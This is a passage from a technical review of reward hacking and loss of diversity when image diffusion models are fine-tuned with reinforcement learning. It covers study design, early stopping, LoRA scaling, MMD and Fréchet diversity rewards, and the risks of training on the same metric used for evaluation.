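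*DeRaDiff* (2026) compares three versions of SDXL trained with progressively weaker penalties, which it labels mildly, moderately and severely reward-hacked. It uses FID to measure the degree of hacking because hacking shows up as drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour. It is plausible that FID tracks hacking in these models, but the paper assumes this rather than testing it, so it can't show whether FID moves before people notice degradation. The models also differ in penalty strength, so they are not successive stages of one run.

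### A study that would settle the order

A small version of the missing study could use one generator, one preference reward and six training runs. Three runs would have no penalty and continue until the images were clearly worse. The other three would have a penalty strong enough to keep the images good. The second group is needed because diversity falls in almost every kind of reward fine-tuning. A metric that drops equally in both groups shows that a model has been trained on a reward, but doesn't predict whether its images will get worse.

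The researchers would save eight checkpoints from each run, spaced by reward gained instead of by steps. Several should come from the beginning, when diversity can fall fastest. Checking the reward every ten steps, as Passaro and colleagues do, is frequent enough to choose the checkpoints.

One group of raters would see pairs of single images with their prompt. The study should compare checkpoints with one another as well as with the base model, because comparisons with the base model alone would make a late decline easy to miss. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn such votes into scores, gives checkpoint i a score sᵢ and sets the probability that it beats checkpoint j to 1/(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)). Suppose the base model has a score of 0, the best checkpoint 3 and a later one 2.5. The two checkpoints would beat the base model 95% and 92% of the time, but the later checkpoint would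 beat the best one only 38% of the time.

A second group would compare rows of eight images from the same prompt. As in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues, they would count the versions of a named attribute, such as pose or background, before choosing the more varied row. Different people would do the two tasks so that an impression of repetition could not influence judgements of single images. Grids of images from different prompts would test for a shared style, and a count of images with broken anatomy or merged objects would cover the faults that Hong and colleagues describe.

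Each metric would need its own noise floor, which the researchers would estimate by measuring the metric's spread over at least 20 batches from the unchanged base model, with the same prompts and number of images as for the checkpoints but fresh seeds. Raters need the same check, so the researchers would have them compare the base model with itself in some trials without telling them.

They would also need to decide in advance what counts as a detected change. Passaro and colleagues treat two configurations as tied if their means differ by no more than the larger of their standard deviations over three seeds. That is reasonable for a table of results but too lenient for an alarm, because two truly equal configurations with normally distributed results would still count as different about 21% of the time.

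With eight checkpoints, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% allows about 0.6% per checkpoint. If the errors are independent and normal, a change must then be about 2.5 standard deviations to count as a detection. Sorokin and colleagues report an error of 0.003 for DINO diversity values of about 0.2. If that is one standard deviation, the metric could detect a diversity loss of about 5%. By the same rule, raters' votes would have to shift by 6 percentage points with 400 independent votes, or 12 points with 100.

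A study with few raters would make any metric appear to move before raters notice degradation. To separate this effect from a real lead, the researchers should repeat the analysis with different numbers of votes and images, including one version in which the metric uses only the eight images the raters saw. If the lead disappears when the number of votes quadruples, it came from having too few votes.

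Measuring the fall in single-image quality from the best checkpoint tends to exaggerate it. The highest of eight noisy scores is usually too high by chance, so the next checkpoint tends to look worse even if quality hasn't changed. Using half the votes to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to measure the fall removes this bias. The study should record both when ratings stop improving and when they start to fall, since the two definitions of reward hacking use different points.

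| What happens in the runs that go bad | What happens in the runs that stay good | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The diversity metric falls before single-image ratings | The metric does not cross its threshold | The metric gives early warning of damage |
| The diversity metric falls before single-image ratings | The metric falls just as much | The metric detects reward fine-tuning but does not predict damage |
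| Single-image ratings fall before the diversity metric | Any result | The metric is too late for this kind of damage |
| The metric and then the row ratings fall, while single-image ratings hold | Neither falls | The metric detects a loss of variety before people do |

The amount of rating required is manageable. Six runs with eight checkpoints each give 48 models to rate. With 80 prompts and five raters each, the row task would need 19,200 comparisons. Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 annotations, averaging 32 seconds per comparison with their final template. At that speed, the row task would take about 170 hours, and the single-image task would add to that. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) reports ten thousand double-blind human evaluations of generated video alongside more than a million GPU-hours of experiments, so some research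 budgets already include human rating on nearly this scale.

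## Should the metrics be watched or trained on?

Developers can use diversity metrics in two ways, even if the metrics don't move before human raters notice a decline. They can measure diversity in a run and act on the results, for example by keeping an earlier checkpoint. They can also add a metric to the reward so that training favours variety. Training on a metric works directly against the loss of variety, but it makes the metric less trustworthy as evidence.

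### Stopping early and scaling back

To stop early, a developer measures the saved checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest reward that still meets a limit, such as 80% of the base model's diversity. The saved checkpoints can be too far apart for this to work well. In the GenEval runs described earlier, almost 90% of the loss of diversity came in the first 30 steps, so a developer who saved checkpoints every 30 steps would have had few options between the base model and a much less diverse one.

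LoRA scaling allows finer adjustment. LoRA leaves the base model's weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction to them, BA, the product of two thin matrices. Multiplying the correction by a number s gives the weights W₀ + s·BA, which are the base model's at s = 0 and the fine-tuned model's at s = 1. A developer can try many values of s on a finished model without retraining it. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, Clark, Vicol and colleagues found that the images changed smoothly as s went from 0 to 1.

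In an idealized case, scaling back has the same effect as stopping early or using a stronger KL penalty. If scaling by s also multiplied every change in log probability by s, the exponential tilt with penalty β would become the tilt with penalty β/s. In the example with four kinds of image, s = 0.2 would turn the result at β = 0.002 into the result at β = 0.01, lowering A's share from 99.3% to 64%. Any difference between the three tools therefore comes from how real networks depart from this ideal, which only experiments can show.

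Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the preference reward HPSv2 and judged the results by PickScore, which they had not trained on. LoRA scaling worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty, and the penalty also needed a separate training run for each strength.

The result is a good reason to try scaling, but the test was probably unfair to the KL penalty. The penalty covered only the last denoising step, while the early steps determine most of an image's layout. HPSv2 and PickScore are also both fine-tuned from OpenCLIP-H, so they may share its errors. The comparison used no diversity metric, so it does not show which tool keeps the most variety at a given reward.

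Clark and colleagues trained their largest model on PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score together, but still reduced the LoRA weights to 0.75 of their trained size to limit overfitting. Passaro and colleagues later concluded from the version of DiffusionNFT trained on several preference rewards that adding rewards does not by itself stop drift or collapse.

As with human ratings, the best of several readings is usually too high by chance, so the developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again with new seeds and prompts.

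### Reading four patterns

A single metric rarely shows what has changed, but several together narrow down the causes. The next table uses invented figures to compare images from four models, all fine-tuned with the same reward, with the base model's images.

| Images measured | Reward | Diversity within prompts | Precision | Recall | Drift (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh batch from the base model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 10 |
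| Model with a new gloss | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40 |
| Model that repeats itself | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Model with odd images | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 25 |
| Model with extra limbs | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 11 |

In the glossy model, reward and drift rise while diversity stays flat. Its images have all moved in roughly the same direction. The distances between them are unchanged, but many now lie outside the base model's range, which lowers both precision and recall. A developer who saw only the fall in recall might mistake it for a collapse in diversity.

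If people like the gloss, it may do no harm on prompts that leave the style open, so prompts that name a plain style are a better test. Clark and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model sometimes produced detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. They also found that a style learned from 45 animal prompts carried over to other subjects, so the test should include subjects absent from training. If the images don't match the requested style, the developer can lower the LoRA scale until they do.

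In the repetitive model, reward rises while diversity and recall fall. Its high precision shows that its images still lie within the base model's range, so the change is mostly that it makes fewer of the kinds of image the base model can make. The 50% fall in diversity measures this loss better than recall, which can exaggerate a slight narrowing. The next step is to check whether the prompts required less variety, as they do when they fix an object's position. If they didn't, an earlier checkpoint or a lower LoRA scale should recover some of it. These metrics give no sign that individual images have got worse.

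If diversity rises while precision falls, the result would look like a success to someone who measured only diversity. The extra variety comes from images unlike the base model's, which may be new compositions or broken pictures. The developer can sort the images by their distance from the nearest base-model image, inspect the 50 farthest, and recompute diversity without the broken ones. If diversity drops back to 0.30, the broken images caused the increase.

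A reward for images that are hard to compress could plausibly produce this pattern. When Clark and colleagues optimized such a reward too far, the images filled with fine texture and lost some of their content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. They did not report diversity or precision for those images.

Set-level metrics can stay steady while more of the individual images have defects. Extra limbs have little effect on the average distance between images or on the distance from the base model, so someone has to look at the images one by one. If people inspect 200 images from each model and the share with defects rises from 5% to 15%, the difference is more than three standard errors, so 200 images are enough to detect it. The base model needs the same inspection, because stopping early cannot remove a fault that was there before fine-tuning.

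### From a set-level metric to a reward for each image

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each image, but diversity is a property of a set of images. Passaro and colleagues therefore reward each image according to how fast the set's diversity score would change if the model generated that image slightly more often. This rate of change is called a functional derivative. When the set is large, removing the image and measuring how much the set's score changes gives nearly the same answer.

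When the metric is average pairwise distance, an image's bonus is its average distance from the model's other images. Suppose images of the same kind are identical, images of different kinds are at distance 1, and a group of 16 contains ten As, four Bs, one C and one D. An A differs from 6 of the other 15 images, so its bonus is 0.4. The bonus is 0.8 for a B and 1 for the C and the D. Another copy of A would lower the bonus of every A. This corrects a fault in the ordinary reward, which scores the hundredth copy of an image as highly as the first.

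The bonus changes which distribution is best. The next table uses the four rewards from the earlier example, no KL penalty, and a bonus weight of 0.1.

| Kind | Share at the optimum | Reward | Weighted bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| B | 30% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| C | 20% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| D | 10% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The totals are equal, so training doesn't favour one kind over another. Without the bonus, the optimum would contain only A.

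With the bonus, the mean reward in this example is 0.29 and the effective number of kinds is 3.60. An exact KL penalty tuned to the same mean reward would give 3.61, so the bonus offers no better trade-off here. But developers of real generators have to penalize changes in the denoising path instead, even when the final images stay the same. A reward computed on the images doesn't penalize those changes, so it could improve on the penalty in practice.

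### One term pushes, the other pulls

A reward for pairwise distance favours any unusual image, good or bad. Passaro and colleagues therefore mainly recommend a reward derived from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the fine-tuned model and the base model:

r_MMD(x) = E[‖x − x′‖^1.75] − E[‖x − y‖^1.75]

Here x is the image being scored, x′ is another image that the current model makes for the same prompt, and y is a base-model image for that prompt. The first term is the average distance from x to the current model's other images, raised to the power 1.75. It rewards images that differ from the rest, which pushes samples apart. The second term is the same average over base-model images. It lowers the reward of images far from those, which pulls samples toward them.

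Suppose each image is a single number, the base model makes −1 and +1 equally often, and the fine-tuned model has collapsed to +1.

| Image scored | Distance term, own images | Distance term, base-model images | MMD reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, the lost kind | 3.36 | 1.68 | +1.68 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| +1, another copy | 0 | 1.68 | −1.68 |
| +2 | 1.00 | 3.92 | −2.92 |
| +3 | 3.36 | 7.34 | −3.98 |

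The pushing term alone would reward −1 and +3 equally, although the base model makes images at −1 and not at +3. With both terms, −1 gets the highest reward in the table and +3 the lowest. Even the image at 0 gets a higher reward than another copy, so training can move the model towards the lost kind before it makes any examples of it. If the two models had the same distribution, the two terms would cancel for every image and the reward would have no effect.

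The power must be below 2 because at exactly 2 the discrepancy reduces to the squared distance between the two averages and cannot detect a loss of spread. At 1.75, it is still much more sensitive to a shift in the mean than to a loss of spread. For the one-dimensional bell curve used earlier, moving the mean from 0 to 1 gives a discrepancy of 0.73, while collapsing every sample onto the mean gives 0.08. An MMD reward of this form should therefore limit drift more strongly than it preserves variety.

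In training, Passaro and colleagues compare each image with the other 23 in its group and with eight base-model images for the same prompt. They measure distances in the generator's compressed representation, so the reward needs no feature encoder. They subtract the group average from this reward and add the result to the normalized task reward. They keep a KL-style penalty to stabilize training.

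They also test two other rewards. The DreamSim version contains only the pushing term, computed on DreamSim features. The Fréchet version rewards images that bring the average features closer to the base model's. It also rewards images far from the current average when the model's spread is too small, and penalizes them when the spread is too large.

### Gains at matched reward

Passaro and colleagues report up to 29% more diversity and up to 12% less drift than their baseline, RAM with a KL penalty, at the same task reward. The two figures come from different rewards. The table shows results on task prompts at a score of 0.96. For each task, the RAM row uses the strongest KL penalty at which all three training runs reached that score.

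| Training | Diversity, GenEval | FID, GenEval | Diversity, OCR | FID, OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | – | 0.258 | – |
| RAM | 0.174 | 120 | 0.192 | 137 |
| RAM with MMD reward | 0.196 | 111 | 0.197 | 125 |
| RAM with Fréchet reward | 0.193 | 112 | 0.213 | 121 |
| RAM with DreamSim reward | 0.225 | 114 | 0.224 | 136 |

The 29% is the DreamSim version's gain on GenEval, from 0.174 to 0.225. The 12% matches the Fréchet version's result on OCR when compared with RAM at the same penalty strength, which had an FID of 138. The MMD version raised diversity by 13% and lowered FID by 8% on GenEval. On OCR it lowered FID by 9%, but its diversity gain was within the variation between training runs.

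The differences between versions are consistent with their reward formulas. The DreamSim reward has no term pulling the model towards the base model, and on OCR it raised diversity by 17% without changing drift. The two rewards that have such a term reduced drift more. None of the rewards restored the base model's diversity, and even the DreamSim version had lost a quarter of it on GenEval.

The new rewards increase training time moderately. They add at most 9% to the time per step. They also slow learning, so the MMD version took about 40% longer to reach 0.95 on GenEval than RAM with the same penalty. It took only 7% longer than RAM with a stronger penalty. This second comparison is fairer because the stronger penalty also reduces drift.

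There is little sign that the added variety came from worse images. On OCR prompts, the DreamSim version's ImageReward score was 1.01, against 1.04 for RAM, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. However, ImageReward only predicts human preference, and the paper contains no human ratings.

Passaro and colleagues warn that pulling the output towards the base model preserves the base model's biases as well as its variety. If a base model shows nearly all doctors as men, the MMD reward will tend to penalize a fine-tuned model that shows men and women equally often, because the second term counts the change as drift from the base model.

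### DRIFT and GARDO

DRIFT's diversity bonus is almost the same as Passaro and colleagues' DreamSim reward. It gives each image its average squared DreamSim distance from the others in its group. Passaro and colleagues show that, after subtracting the group average, this equals twice their reward. DRIFT also caps the bonus and standardizes it separately.

Liu and colleagues instead derive the bonus using potential-based reward shaping. At each denoising step, the model receives as a reward the discounted change in a diversity measure d, written γ·d(next) − d(current), where γ is a discount factor. When these rewards are discounted and summed over a whole generation, the intermediate values cancel, leaving γ^T·d(final image) − d(initial noise), where T is the number of steps. Liu and colleagues set d(initial noise) to zero, so only the final image's term remains.

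The paper presents a theorem that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimum when the total bonus is the same however a generation ends, but here the total is larger for images that differ from their group, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In the example with four kinds of image, the same type of bonus moves the optimum from A alone to shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the optimum did stay the same, the bonus could only delay the collapse.

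DRIFT reports between about 4% and 81% more diversity at matched reward. This gain cannot all be attributed to the bonus, because DRIFT makes two other changes. It adds noise to the prompt's representation during training, and it generates twice as many candidates as it needs, then learns from a subset with similar rewards. This tends to exclude images with extreme rewards, which would otherwise narrow the distribution too quickly.

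Adding a diversity bonus to the advantage can reward a bad image for being unusual. Suppose an image's reward is half a standard deviation below its group's average, which gives it an advantage of −0.5, and its diversity bonus is +0.8. The total is +0.3, so training makes the bad image more likely. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by weighting the advantage instead. It increases the advantage of high-quality images that also differ from the rest, and limits the increase so that the advantage never changes sign. This protects against odd images that the reward model scores badly, but does little about those it wrongly scores well.

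He and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network that generates points in several clusters. With a strong KL penalty the reward did not rise, and with a weak one the output collapsed. The diversity-weighted advantage alone found all the high-reward clusters, including the one that the pretrained network produced least often. The toy problem leaves out the main danger, which is that the feature encoder used to compare images can measure their differences wrongly. In the toy problem, every distance between points is real variety.

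GARDO also changes the KL penalty in a way that affects which scores a developer can still use as monitors. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other scores, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 30% on the others gets 0.60. GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images in each batch with the largest differences, and He et al. report that this is enough to prevent reward hacking.

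A rise in ImageReward is then weaker evidence than usual, because ImageReward has already influenced the training. The logged KL divergence is also somewhat less informative, because GARDO periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which brings the divergence back to near zero. Measuring the total drift requires a separate comparison with the original base model.

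### Rewards built on FID

FID can also be used as a reward, and Passaro and colleagues describe two methods from 2026 that do this. LOO-FID scores an image by how much the Fréchet distance to real images changes when that image is left out. DistWise computes the FID between a large generated set and real images and uses it as a reward for the set.

The main practical difficulty is sample size. FID needs large sets of images, and removing one image from a set of 10,000 changes the mean and covariance by only about one part in 10,000. Recomputing the distance for every image would also be slow. The functional derivative solves this by using one calculation of the means and covariances to supply the rewards for all the images.

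A single training step produces too few images to estimate the feature statistics reliably, so Passaro and colleagues keep a running average in which each step's 1,152 images receive a weight of 5%. Images from more than 30 steps earlier still carry about a fifth of the total weight. The reward could therefore lag behind the fastest part of a collapse, which took only about 30 steps in their GenEval runs.

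The choice of reference images matters more for a reward than for a monitor. If a monitor compares generated images that have cleaner compositions with cluttered COCO photographs, it gives a misleading reading, which a developer can ignore. A reward based on the same comparison would train the generator to add clutter. Using base-model images as the reference avoids this but brings in the base model's biases.

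The visible artefacts in *AdvFD* and the generators that beat real photographs on FID show that a very low FID is poor evidence that images look real. A reinforcement-learning reward may be harder to exploit so precisely. In Passaro and colleagues' method, the Fréchet reward is a number attached to each finished image, and no gradient passes through the encoder to indicate which pixels to change. But a generator can still drift towards images that happen to score well, as with any other reward.

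### When a metric becomes a target

A diversity metric is useful as a monitor because it usually rises and falls with the variety that people care about. Training on it rewards any change that raises the score, even one that adds no useful variety. For example, random colour casts, stray objects and distortions can all increase the distance between images.

In 2023, Clark and colleagues tried to stop DRaFT from collapsing by adding a term to the aesthetic reward for the dissimilarity between images in the same training batch. They tried Euclidean distance and LPIPS as measures of dissimilarity, and neither worked satisfactorily. A large weight on LPIPS made the images in a batch differ more, but the aesthetic score fell and the images became overly stylized.

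The design of the diversity term may have contributed to the failure. To save computation, the term compared each image with only one other, and the small runs used batches of four. If the batches drew prompts at random from the 45 animal prompts, only about 2% of the pairs shared a prompt. The term would then have rewarded differences between cats and horses far more than differences among cats. DRaFT also passes gradients through the reward, which lets training find the changes in colour and texture that LPIPS responds to. The experiment is a reason to be wary of this kind of term, but it doesn't prove that every diversity reward fails.

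The problem is measurable in the OCR runs with the DreamSim reward, where Passaro and colleagues trained on DreamSim's DINO branch and kept its OpenCLIP branch for evaluation.

| Model | DINO, OCR prompts | OpenCLIP, OCR prompts | DINO, general prompts | OpenCLIP, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.372 | 0.274 |
| RAM | 0.292 | 0.192 | 0.358 | 0.252 |
| RAM with DreamSim reward | 0.355 | 0.224 | 0.399 | 0.281 |

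On OCR prompts, the final model's diversity is 16% above the base model's when measured with the DINO branch, which was used in training, but 13% below it when measured with the OpenCLIP branch, which was not. A developer who looked only at the DINO branch would conclude that fine-tuning had increased variety.

Not all of this disagreement comes from training on the metric, since the two branches already disagreed for plain RAM. In this case, the gain over plain RAM is a much more reliable measure of what the reward achieved than the absolute level. The gain was 22% on the trained branch and 17% on the other, and on general prompts it was between 11% and 12% on both. Most of the improvement therefore also appears in an encoder that wasn't used in training.

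DRIFT's results are less clear. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat penalized GRPO by a third on DreamSim diversity but by only 3% on the Vendi Score, as would be expected if the bonus had mainly improved the metric used in training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, its lead was larger on the Vendi Score (25%) than on DreamSim diversity (17%). The Vendi Scores also pool different prompts, so they could miss a real gain within each prompt.

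### How independent is a held-out encoder?

Developers can keep some encoders out of training and use only those to judge the result. Passaro and colleagues are strict about this in most respects. When a version trains on an encoder, they exclude from the comparison every score based on that encoder or a closely related one. For the DreamSim version, this rules out the DINO branch of DreamSim. It also rules out the Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features, because DINOv2 is a later model from the DINO family.

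The rule still leaves some overlap. The 29% gain comes from the OpenCLIP branch of DreamSim. DreamSim's developers tuned both branches to match human similarity judgements, so both could share errors learned from that task. The Fréchet version was trained partly on CLIP features, and OpenCLIP is a similar network trained on different data. Passaro and colleagues consider OpenCLIP different enough to count, which is reasonable but hard to verify.

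The MMD reward provides the cleanest test because it uses no pretrained encoder, so any encoder can still be used for evaluation. Its 13% gain on GenEval is smaller than the headline figure, but it is better evidence that a distributional reward can preserve variety. Clark and colleagues' test of LoRA scaling was weak by this standard because the same network produced both the training reward and the evaluation score.

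A few broken images among near-copies raise the average pairwise distance under almost any encoder that detects the damage. A developer who trains on this metric therefore still has to check precision and look at the images, even after changing the encoder. Every version of the test will miss defects that none of the encoders detect, such as an extra finger.

A held-out score also loses its independence when developers repeatedly use it to choose models. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each with a different weight on the diversity bonus, and keeps the one that a held-out encoder scores as most diverse. The encoder wasn't used in training, but this selection still favours models whose diversity it overestimates. If the 20 models are equally diverse and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high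 on average. Scoring the chosen model again on images from new seeds removes the part of this error that comes from sampling. It doesn't remove the encoder's consistent biases, such as scoring varied colours above varied poses, so the final comparison needs an encoder that played no part in the selection, or people who judge whole sets of images.
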